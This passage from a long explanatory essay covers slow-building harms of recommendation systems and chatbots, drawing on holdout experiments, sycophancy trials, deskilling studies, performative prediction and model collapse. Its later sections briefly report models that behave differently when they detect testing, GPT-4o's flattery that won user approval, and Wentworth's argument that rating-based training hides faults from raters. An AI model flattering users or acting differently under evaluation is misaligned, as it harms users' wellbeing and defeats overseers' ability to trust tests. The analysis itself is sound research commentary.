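The belief that reversals are rare comes from experiments that ran long enough to show both the early and the late effect. These experiments are an unusual sample. Sigerson and colleagues say that teams tend to stop ordinary experiments that show very large effects, good or bad, and reserve long holdouts for the changes that matter most.

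Wrong conclusions from short tests are also hard to detect. If a team drops a change after two bad weeks, nobody learns whether the results would have recovered. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos, for example, would have failed a three-week test judged by watch time alone. If a team launches a change to everyone after two good weeks, no group remains without it, so the team has no comparison that would reveal a later loss.

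Participants also thought the published literature is biased in the other direction and overstates reversals, because a surprising result makes a better paper than a test in which the second month looked like the first. Sigerson and colleagues treat the lack of systematic public evidence on how effects develop as an open problem. Their claim that reversals are rare is therefore not a measured rate, though it deserves some weight because it comes from people who have seen thousands of experiments between them.

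Even a low rate can matter if a platform makes many changes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, estimates in *Better Feeds* (2025) that a platform might make dozens or hundreds of changes to its recommendation algorithms in a year. Suppose a company launches 100 changes in a year, each of which raises activity by 0.1 percent in the short run but does hidden long-run harm of 0.06 percent. With b at 0.5 again, the company predicts a long-run gain of 0.05 percent from each change but actually loses 0.01 percent. If the effects add up, it expects to gain 5 percent over the year and instead loses 1 percent. An ordinary experiment on a single change could not detect a loss of 0.01 percent, however long it ran.

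### Holdout groups

A company can catch this kind of accumulated loss with a holdout group, a random set of users who keep the old version while everyone else receives the year's changes. Comparing the two groups a year later shows the combined effect of the changes. Facebook's group with fewer quality filters was a slightly different kind of holdout, since it lacked one set of features rather than all the new ones. Sigerson and colleagues do not cover measuring many changes at once, although it may be the only way to detect small losses of this sort.

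Many platforms keep some kind of holdout group, but few have many long experiments on individual changes, and most never publish the results. Meta, however, has published results from a long-running group of users who saw no advertisements, and Twitter has published results from a group who kept a feed without personalized ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that people in Twitter's group, which began in 2016, saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users.

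Companies are reluctant to run holdouts partly because engineers have to keep the old version running and the people in the holdout miss out on improvements. In a related practice, Meta says it does not act immediately on a small amount of rule-breaking content so that it can measure how well its safety work performs. As a result, some users see posts that the company already wants to remove.

Incentives also favor short-term results, because investors look at quarterly growth and companies reward teams for quick gains. A change that will please users in a year may reduce their activity in the first month, and a manager has to defend it while it looks like a failure. By the time the benefit appears, the team has usually moved on to other work.

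A company also needs long experiments to learn a good surrogate. It can avoid the problem of free time and other hidden factors by comparing early and late effects across many past experiments, instead of comparing users. But it needs at least as many long experiments as there are early measurements in the formula. The errors in the early and late figures also move together, because both come from the same users, and this can create a false relationship when each experiment has only a small effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe how shuffling users at random into fake experiments, in which nothing changed, still makes the early effects appear to predict the late ones. Taking the early effect from one half of each real experiment's users and the late effect from the other half removes this false relationship.

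Without long experiments, companies rely on records of ordinary behaviour, which can be badly misleading. When Goli and colleagues applied several standard methods to Pandora's ordinary records, the results suggested that more ads would reduce subscriptions to the paid, ad-free service, but the experiment showed that more ads increased them. Workshop participants from two companies said that such formulas had nevertheless agreed well with long-run results when they used them to make launch decisions. A formula's estimate of an effect can be too large or too small and still lead to the right decision in most cases.

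The Knight-Georgetown Institute's Better Feeds proposes that platforms start a new holdout group every year, keep it for at least 12 months, publish the results and let an outside auditor check them. The audit matters because the company controls both sides of the comparison. If engineers stop retraining the models that serve the holdout group, its feed gets worse, and the year's changes look better than they were. Under the proposal, people in the holdout would still get changes that only reduce immediate harm, such as protection against content that encourages suicide.

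### What the platforms' evidence leaves out

Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* has 25 authors, 15 of whom list an affiliation with a company, either a platform or a firm that sells testing or software tools. Employees know things that outsiders can't find out, and several of their results reflect badly on their employers. But each company decides what its staff may publish. The Pandora researchers thank the company for letting them present their findings and say they agreed not to discuss what those findings meant for its policy.

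"Long run" also means a much shorter time here than in forestry. It was 63 days for Netflix, 21 months for Pandora, and a few months to a year for most of the other experiments. Facebook's result on quality filters covers two years, and the holdout groups from which Meta and Twitter published results also ran for years. Nothing in this literature shows whether an effect that has levelled off after 15 months stays level for ten years.

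The most serious gap is in the target. Platforms test whether early activity predicts later retention, and retention is itself a proxy for whether the service is good for the people who use it. A person can return every day to something they would rather give up. If a surrogate index predicted retention perfectly, it would still not detect this. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for typical experiments to measure, which may mean that the effects are small or that the experiments are too short and too small. (Slow harm to well-being and skills is a subject of its own.)

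Companies can ask people about the target directly. Five of the seven platforms at the earlier workshop already used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as whether a post was worth the reader's time. Few people answer, so the companies train models to predict what everyone else would have said, and use those predictions in the ranking formula. The predictions are another weak proxy. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between the predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4 percent of the variation.

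### Do the findings apply to chatbots?

Sigerson and colleagues suggest, in their only sentence on chatbots, that a similar problem may arise when the change is a tweak to the model or its standing instructions rather than a new ranking algorithm.

The exceptions probably apply to chatbots better than the rule does. GPT-4o's flattery resembles the clickbait cases, since it raised the approval that OpenAI measured and made the answers worse. An experiment on Bing may be an even closer parallel. Microsoft deliberately made search results less relevant for some users, who spent more effort refining their queries to finish the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A chatbot that gives slightly worse answers could likewise receive more messages at first, as people rephrase their questions, and a company that counted messages would mistake this for success.

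The reassuring findings are harder to apply to new chatbot models. Netflix's 95 percent comes from small adjustments to a mature service, where most versions made no detectable difference. Workshop participants warned that the simple surrogates work poorly for new products and radical changes to old ones. A new chatbot model can change every answer at once, so the value of b from experiments on its predecessor may no longer apply.

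Experiments that randomize users also miss effects on other people. Hohnhold and colleagues say that their experiments could not show how advertisers or website owners would react, and Cunningham and colleagues say the same about the people who produce posts. For chatbots, these other people include whoever reads the emails, marks the essays or maintains the code that users produce with them.

A chatbot company could run a long holdout fairly easily because it can keep an old model available, as OpenAI showed when it restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day. The company would have to pay to run the old model for a year and withhold improvements from the people using it. Sigerson and colleagues point to another difficulty, which arises when the treatment keeps changing during a long experiment. If the company replaced its main model three times during the year, the holdout would show the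 combined effect of the replacements, but not the effect of each one.

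## Which effects of deployed AI build up slowly?

A platform can run an experiment for two years and learn only whether people keep using the service. Some effects of AI may build up in those same people over thousands of exchanges that each look harmless. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) separates primary effects, which are a model's outputs, from secondary effects on how people live and work and tertiary effects that accumulate over longer periods. Its example is "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions linked to heavy chatbot use, which it attributes to cumulative use rather than to any single answer.

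Anyone who read a few of GPT-4o's flattering answers could see what was wrong with them, but detecting slow effects would take long comparisons. The main candidates are declines in users' well-being and judgment, in their skills, and in the quality of the data that developers use to train and judge models. All three have plausible mechanisms, but measurements of them are limited.

### Why training favours the agreeable reply

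When a result arrives long after the actions that led to it, a learning algorithm can't easily identify which action was responsible. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, apply this credit-assignment problem to chatbots that give personal advice. Benefits such as less regret, better relationships and progress towards a goal may take weeks to appear, and developers rarely see them. Developers therefore train on what they can collect at once, such as which of two replies a person prefers.

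Suppose a chatbot sends someone 200 needlessly agreeable replies in a month, and each lowers their well-being at the end of the month by 0.001 standard deviations (the usual unit for how much people differ from one another). If the effects add up, their well-being ends the month 0.2 standard deviations lower. An experiment would need about 16 million people in each group to detect the effect of one reply. If the same reply raises the user's immediate rating by 0.2 standard deviations, about 400 ratings of each kind of reply are enough to detect the increase, and they arrive the same day, so training will favor the agreeable replies.

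By the same arithmetic, a trial of ordinary size can detect a harm that is far too faint for training to correct reply by reply. Researchers who gave 400 people an agreeable chatbot for a month, and another 400 a plain one, would have a good chance of detecting the accumulated loss.

Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, and rating each reply separately would miss this effect.

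Anderson and colleagues suggest three longer-range signals, each taking more effort than the last. The first is to score replies for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to take another person's perspective. The second is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, though that prediction is a surrogate and has a surrogate's weaknesses. The third is to compare whole conversations by how people feel about them later. They concede that follow-ups are difficult and raise privacy problems, but argue that the proxies now in use also shape people's lives, without any audit. They propose an optional mode rather than a new default.

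*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, calls this general pattern "alignment myopia", a narrow focus on what users prefer in the moment, with too little attention to what follows. The paper compares immediate benefits with possible long-term harms to thinking, relationships, emotions and identity. For example, AI companionship may lead people to withdraw from others later, and faster work may erode their expertise. The paper reviews existing studies and presents no new data. It also warns against copying the remedy that recommendation systems adopted, because platforms mostly measured "long-term value" as retention.

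One experiment shows directly that early preferences mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered an open model's internal calculations to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and expressed interest in a lasting bond, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each of 2,028 British adults was assigned one of five versions and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

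In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions significantly more helpful. Developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, and here they would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold.

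Attachment did not fade in the same way. People given warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person fell into this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The evidence for that estimate is suggestive at best, since it comes from a one-sided test, which looked only for an increase, with a p-value of 0.025.

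### What trials of chatbot use have found

The randomized trials of general chatbots last between two and four weeks, and most compare one way of using a chatbot with another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) had 1,364 Americans discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. It varied whether they typed or spoke and whether the topics were personal.

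Two trials compared chatbots with other activities. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study in which first-semester students talked to a supportive chatbot, texted another student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

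*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach by taking AI away from people who already used it. The study recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Effect on well-being or social life (SD = standard deviations) |
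|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Warm against cold chatbot | Emotional health 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05); social health +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Agreeable against neutral chatbot | Satisfaction with real social contact 0.20 SD lower; time spent with others unchanged |
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Text against voice, and different topics | No significant effects of the assigned conditions, in the revised version |
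| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | Two weeks against one day without AI | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower without AI; emotional state and broader well-being not significantly different |
| UBC Psychology | 296, two weeks | Chatbot, journal or texting a peer | Only texting a peer lowered loneliness |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | three weeks | Companion chatbot against word games | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |

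Kirk and colleagues found no clear difference in emotional health between people who used warm and cold versions of a chatbot for a month, and their estimate is precise enough to rule out a difference much larger than 0.05 standard deviations. But everyone in that comparison used a chatbot, so it would miss a harm common to all versions. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month slightly worse off than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

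Fang and colleagues' results changed between versions of their paper. The March 2025 version reported that people who spoke to ChatGPT were less lonely than people who typed, but that this advantage disappeared with heavy use. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The first version also found that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialized less, a result that other writers often repeat. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have talked longer. Denton and colleagues cite this trial when they write that AI can contribute to withdrawal and loneliness, though the trial can't support a claim that strong.

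The deactivation trial comes closest to testing ordinary use. An improvement of 0.10 standard deviations is small and would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. People without AI also reported more in-person contact, by 0.18 standard deviations, and did not report working longer or shorter hours. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. In written comments, 42 percent of the group without AI said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

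There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Participants knew which group they were in, and Zhao and colleagues paid them $80 for two weeks of abstinence and $5.71 for one day. About 86 percent of the two-week group finished the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group. The researchers had chosen a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times as large as the one they found. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was larger, at 0.16, even though logs no longer showed a clear difference in ChatGPT use between the groups.

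The best hint of a slow build-up comes from the same trial. People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer gained more from going without it, whereas daily minutes of use made no difference. Years of use might replace the habit of asking other people. But nobody was assigned to start using ChatGPT in a particular year, so early adopters may differ from later ones in some way that makes a break from AI do them more good.

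Trials have found even less evidence of effects on judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues found that an agreeable chatbot had no effect after three weeks on intellectual humility or on how people rated themselves against the average person. A separate study of 1,099 people found that a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make users blame the other party in a conflict more than a conversation with a neutral one did. Other experiments have found that one such conversation makes people less willing to consider their own part in a quarrel, so the evidence conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues did find that agreeable chatbots narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask an AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family.

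Observational studies run for longer. 404 Media describes one that surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and linked chatbot use with loneliness. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, apparently about the same study, reports that lonely people turned to chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier but did not lower their broader sense of social connection. The researchers urged caution. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found no significant direct link between using a companion chatbot for company and later well-being (−0.05, interval −0.12 to 0.03), only an indirect one through less contact with people.

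A chatbot designed to support well-being did better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested the app, called Flourish, at several institutions. Positive feelings rose, and loneliness fell faster over the semester than in the comparison group. This fits Anderson and colleagues' claim that the objective matters, although Flourish differs from ChatGPT in many ways besides its training signal.

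These trials don't show what happens after a year. Extending Ibrahim and colleagues' loss of 0.20 standard deviations in three weeks linearly gives about 3.5 after twelve months, which is implausibly large for an average user. The effect must level off somewhere, as the effect of Pandora's advertisements did after more than a year, but three weeks of data can't show where. Users might not object as the loss grows. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the agreeable one. The people who most need Anderson and colleagues' optional well-being mode may therefore be the least likely to switch it on.

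### What people can do after the help is gone

Skill loss has a simpler mechanism. People keep a skill by using it, and a tool that does the work removes the practice. Performance may stay the same or improve while the tool is on, so the ordinary measure of output doesn't show the loss. Denton and colleagues note the irony that people need the expertise that AI use may erode to supervise the AI.

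*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) comes nearest to measuring the loss of skill. It used records from four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced software that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors still performed some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

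Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Inexperience is also unlikely to explain it, because each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations.

The study's weakness is that it compared two periods without randomizing doctors to work with or without the software, and it had no similar group of centres that carried on without it. The number of examinations also rose by about three quarters between the periods, so doctors may have been more rushed or seen different patients. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in about 25 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Randomized trials generally find that such software raises detection, so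 either the doctors' own contribution had fallen a long way or something else about the examinations had changed. The study doesn't show which. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, unless what faded was attention and not ability.

Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. The study lasted four times as long as the follow-up in Poland, but following one group through a year of AI use doesn't show what would have happened to them without it.

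Randomized experiments give cleaner evidence on a related question, whether people learn less in the first place. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students maths practice with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that offered hints but withheld answers, or with neither. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than those with neither, but 17 percent lower on an exam they then took without it. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 percent and left exam scores about the same as without AI.

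Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among 52 software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for the others. They also did not finish significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code.

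These experiments last hours or days, so they show that help can replace learning but not that months of help erode a skill already learned. The longest relevant record comes from aviation. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) mentions pilots who lose flying skill by relying on autopilot. When Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off, the pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well. They struggled more with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. If the pattern carries over, people who leave checking and reasoning to a chatbot may lose those skills sooner than the ones they use for the routine parts of their jobs.

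A profession could also lose a skill without any individual losing it. Suppose people work for 40 years and one fortieth of the profession retires each year. If every newcomer from today learns with AI and never acquires some unaided skill, a quarter of the profession will lack it in ten years and all of it in forty. Foresters converted their woods on a similar schedule, one plot a year. In the early years, colleagues trained the old way would catch most of the newcomers' mistakes, so average performance would look reassuring.

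### When deployment changes the test

A forecast can change what it forecasts. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of an election prediction that brings out voters for the underdog. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*. In ordinary machine learning, developers choose parameters θ that make the average loss, or error, as small as possible on data from a fixed source. In performative prediction the source depends on the model in use, so the data follow a distribution D(θ). The quantity that matters is the performative risk:

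PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a data point and ℓ is the loss. The model θ appears twice because it makes the predictions and also shifts the data used to score it.

Developers usually respond by retraining. They deploy a model θₜ, collect new data and fit the next one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles if

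ε < γ/β

ε measures how strongly the world reacts, meaning how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. When the condition holds, each retraining multiplies the distance to the resting point by at most εβ/γ.

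Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers tune a chatbot's agreeableness, on a scale of 0 to 100, to match the average level that users say they want. People who have never used a chatbot want 20, and each point of agreeableness they get used to raises the level they want by ε points. With a squared loss, ½(z − θ)², where z is the level a user wants and θ is the chatbot's level, the strong convexity γ and the smoothness β both equal 1, so the chatbot's level settles under repeated retraining if ε is below 1.

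| Round of training | Model, ε = 0.5 | Users then want | Model, ε = 1.1 | Users then want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 42 |
| 2 | 30 | 35 | 42 | 66.2 |
| 3 | 35 | 37.5 | 66.2 | 92.8 |
| Later | approaches 40 | approaches 40 | never settles | runs off the scale |

With ε at 0.5, the developer sees the gap between the model and its users shrink from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, so every test shows progress. By the end the model matches its users exactly, and the users want twice as much agreement as they did at the start. The performative risk measures only how well the model fits the people it has helped to shape, not whether the change was good for them.

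The speed also depends on ε. At 0.9, closing half of the remaining distance would take between six and seven retrainings, or more than three years if a developer retrained twice a year. A developer comparing one release with the previous one would see very little change.

The theorem's guarantee does not cover large neural networks, because their losses don't have the single smooth valley that γ describes, and real users don't respond linearly. But Kirk and colleagues did find a response in the direction that would feed the loop. Four weeks with a warm chatbot increased people's later wish for AI companionship, while a single conversation had no significant effect after a month. They suggest that the AI people use may partly shape which AI they want later. We can't tell from their trial how large ε is, which determines whether the loop makes a minor correction or runs away.

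Trivedi and colleagues describe a version that would also involve skill. In their hypothetical hospital, junior radiologists learn from scans that an AI has already marked, while their seniors lose practice. The doctors confirm the AI's suggestions, and developers train the next model on those confirmations. Agreement between the doctors and the AI would rise, and a hospital that took agreement as a sign of accuracy would conclude that accuracy had improved, even though the doctors and the AI could be making the same mistakes.

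### Models trained on model output

People now publish large amounts of model-generated text and images, and developers collect training data from the same places. Models that learn from the output of earlier models can lose quality over successive generations, which is called model collapse.

When each new model learns from its predecessor's output, rare kinds of sentence tend to disappear first. Suppose one kind makes up one in 1,000 of the original texts, and each model learns from 1,000 samples. The chance that the first sample contains no such sentence is about 37 percent, and a model that only copies frequencies will then never produce one again. After five rounds, the chance that this kind of sentence has disappeared is about 73 percent. Common sentences survive, so the average output can look fine for a while as the variety shrinks.

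*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed this with a small language model of 125 million parameters. The researchers trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Each generation's data replaced the previous data. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original text, performance degraded much less.

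Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) made the difference precise in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They analysed linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship, and compared two policies. If each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to the pile, the error after n generations is at most

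1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original. That comes to about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. Their experiments with language, image and molecule models showed the same contrast. Keeping the original data limits the damage because the real examples continue to anchor the fit.

Later work disagrees about how far this reassurance goes. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) shows that, in a similar simple setting, even one synthetic example in 1,000 can eventually stop a growing data set from improving the model. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) replies that researchers use the term in eight different senses, and that the most alarming predictions assume practices developers don't follow, such as discarding all earlier data.

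In practice, training on model output has so far helped models more than it has hurt them. Model-generated text made up most of the training data for Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024. Microsoft reported that on some science and mathematics tests, Phi-4 beat the model that had generated much of that text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples made with its R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics.

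These successes are a weak test of model collapse. The developers selected the synthetic examples, and in mathematics a program can check the answers, which adds information that the model didn't supply. They also trained only one new model from a strong one, and collapse takes many such steps. The usual benchmarks measure average performance, so they can miss the loss of unusual outputs, which disappear first. To measure collapse properly, a developer would have to train successive models with and without the machine-written part of the web and compare how much variety they keep. No major developer seems to have published such a comparison.

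A shrinking supply of new human writing may matter more than contamination. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, after ChatGPT appeared, especially on topics that ChatGPT handles well. Activity in programmers' communities on Reddit did not fall, perhaps because people go there partly for company. Denton and colleagues also cite an economic argument that people add to general knowledge partly as a by-product of their own learning, so they may add less when they get answers on demand. Later models would then have fewer new examples to learn from, even if developers filtered out every machine-written page.

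### Which of these resembles the soil

The archive of human text is least like the soil reserve that made the first spruce crop look good, because training on a document doesn't use it up. Developers can keep a 2021 copy of the web and train on it indefinitely, whereas no forester could store the soil of a beech wood. New writing on new subjects is more like the soil, since it has to keep arriving. Performative prediction differs from both. The user preferences that a model predicts shift as the model changes, and early results look good because the users have adapted.

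AI's effect on users' social lives only partly fits this pattern. A person might get quick help from a chatbot for a long time while friendships that depended on small requests slowly weaken, and notice only when they need more than an answer. But in Zhao and colleagues' trial, people reported more contact and less loneliness within two weeks of giving up AI. Forest soil doesn't recover that fast, so the comparison is weak unless the people with the most to lose were among those the trial excluded because they wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week.

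Of the effects of deployed AI, the loss of human skill best fits the pattern of slow feedback. Most of the doctors, programmers and editors who now check AI's work learned their trade before AI could do it for them, and their corrections are part of why early deployments look good. A hospital that records only results obtained with AI is measuring the software and this earlier training together. As these people retire or get out of practice, results could get worse even if the software stays the same. The Polish figures are the most direct sign that this has begun anywhere, though there are other possible explanations for them. The figures exist only because the centres kept doing some examinations with the software turned off.

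## Can repeated correction handle failures that are rare, unnoticed or irreversible?

Tests before release miss slow harms, such as the loss of skill, and other problems too. Developers usually respond by releasing a system in stages, watching what happens and repairing what goes wrong. OpenAI has argued for this since 2023, saying that no laboratory can foresee every way people will use or abuse a system and that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

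Defenders of repeated correction often compare it with aviation, which has no general theory of why aircraft crash. When metal fatigue destroys an engine, regulators order inspections for it, and flying becomes safer one cause at a time. AI developers have also corrected problems after release. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and YouTube changed a recommendation system that had originally just maximized clicks.

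John Wentworth, one of the approach's best-known critics, accepts much of this. He works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he writes that people can probably fix the problems they can see, or at least avoid making them worse. He therefore wants researchers to concentrate on the cases where trial and correction doesn't work. It can fail because the problem never occurs during the trial, because nobody recognizes it, or because there is no second trial.

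### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and developers run n independent tests. The chance that every test comes out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record still leaves plausible, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−pn), so pn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

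p ≈ 3/n

A system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail 3 times in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that.

To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, developers would need 3 billion tests without a failure. At one second each, run one after another, these would take about 95 years, as long as a spruce rotation. Developers can shorten this to three and a half days, as foresters could not, by running 10,000 copies of a model at once. Reading the results is harder. If an automatic checker raises a false alarm on one answer in 10,000, people will have 300,000 harmless answers to look through.

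Staged release makes the first users into testers. The table follows a hypothetical system that fails 3 times in 100,000 uses.

| Stage | Uses | Expected failures | Highest rate that a clean record would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 10,000 | 0.3 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Limited release | 10 million | 300 | 3 in 10 million |
| Full release | 1 billion | 30,000 | 3 in 1 billion |

The tests before release have a 74 percent chance of finding nothing. The limited release produces about 300 failures, and if developers notice and repair the fault then, they prevent about 30,000 more. This is a good argument for gradual release if 300 failures are tolerable, as they would be for rude replies but not for working instructions for a weapon.

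The bound also holds only if the tests are a fair sample of what users will do. Suppose one request in 1,000 takes a form that the testers never thought of, and the system fails on 1 percent of those. It would then fail 10,000 times in a billion uses, and the testers could miss every failure no matter how many of their own questions they asked. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

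Developers can learn more from a small sample than how many failures it contains. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, so researchers can estimate how likely a question was to produce a bad answer even if it didn't produce one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each question would bring out an unwanted behavior, took the highest values in the sample, and extrapolated how these grow as the number of questions rises.

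Suppose the worst of 100 questions brings out the behavior one time in 100,000, the worst of 1,000 one time in 10,000, and the worst of 10,000 one time in 1,000. If the trend continues, the worst of a million will bring it out one time in ten. The developers would then know to expect the behavior, although their own tests had probably never shown it.

Jones and colleagues report that they could predict when unwanted behaviors would emerge, including help with dangerous chemistry, across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. At that upper limit, a developer could use 10,000 tests to forecast behavior over 10 million uses. A billion uses is 100 times more than that. The method resembles grading a young stand by its height instead of waiting to weigh the timber, and it has the same limitation. Researchers have to know which behavior to look for, and their questions have to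 resemble the ones users will ask.

### Faults that stop being visible

Wentworth is more worried about failures that go unnoticed. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some will fix bugs, but it is easier to make the program fail silently, so over time the dashboard shows fewer errors while customers run into problems that nobody at the company can see.

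Wentworth thinks that training a model on people's ratings works the same way. Raters systematically overlook some kinds of mistake, so training removes the mistakes they catch and favors the ones they miss, even if the model is too simple to plan deception. He calls the method "uniquely terrible" because it makes the remaining problems harder to see.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 100 faults, of which raters can recognize 80. Training removes 72 of the recognizable faults and none of the others, leaving 8 that raters can recognize and 20 that they can't. The model is much better, but the raters will believe that 90 percent of the faults are gone when the true figure is 72 percent, and they can't recognize most of the faults that remain. If training also made some recognizable faults unrecognizable, the raters' estimate would be further off.

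Nobody has measured these proportions in a real model, so Wentworth's claim that the method makes a catastrophe without warning signs "far more likely" is a prediction based on how the method works. GPT-4o's flattery partly supports him because it did well on user ratings, but ordinary users recognized it within days. Developers can also keep some checks out of training, as Chen and colleagues did with the hidden benchmark in their study of automated researchers.

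Wentworth considers the objection that organizations routinely reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. He replies that these problems do come out, usually after a disaster, and that with twentieth-century technology it was hard for any one disaster to kill everybody. This reply will persuade only people who already expect AI to be far more powerful than that technology.

His other examples concern people who don't know what to look for. Someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage, tests it, finds that it works as promised and publishes the plans. It never occurs to them to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb, and more tests of how well it generates power would not lead them to ask.

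Even a correct warning may not help. Wentworth describes a medieval lord who watches an enemy prepare gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. If one adviser tells him that the powder will explode and another that the preparation is a ceremony that lets the enemy see from afar, he doesn't know enough to choose between them. He could test the first claim only by following instructions he doesn't understand, from an adviser he may not trust.

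Leaded gasoline is his closest parallel to the spruce forests. The lead made engines run more smoothly, but no laboratory test of an engine could have shown what it would do to the people who breathed it. Showing the harm would have required a test lasting decades on a large population, and selling the fuel to the public was in effect that test.

### The air conditioner with one hose

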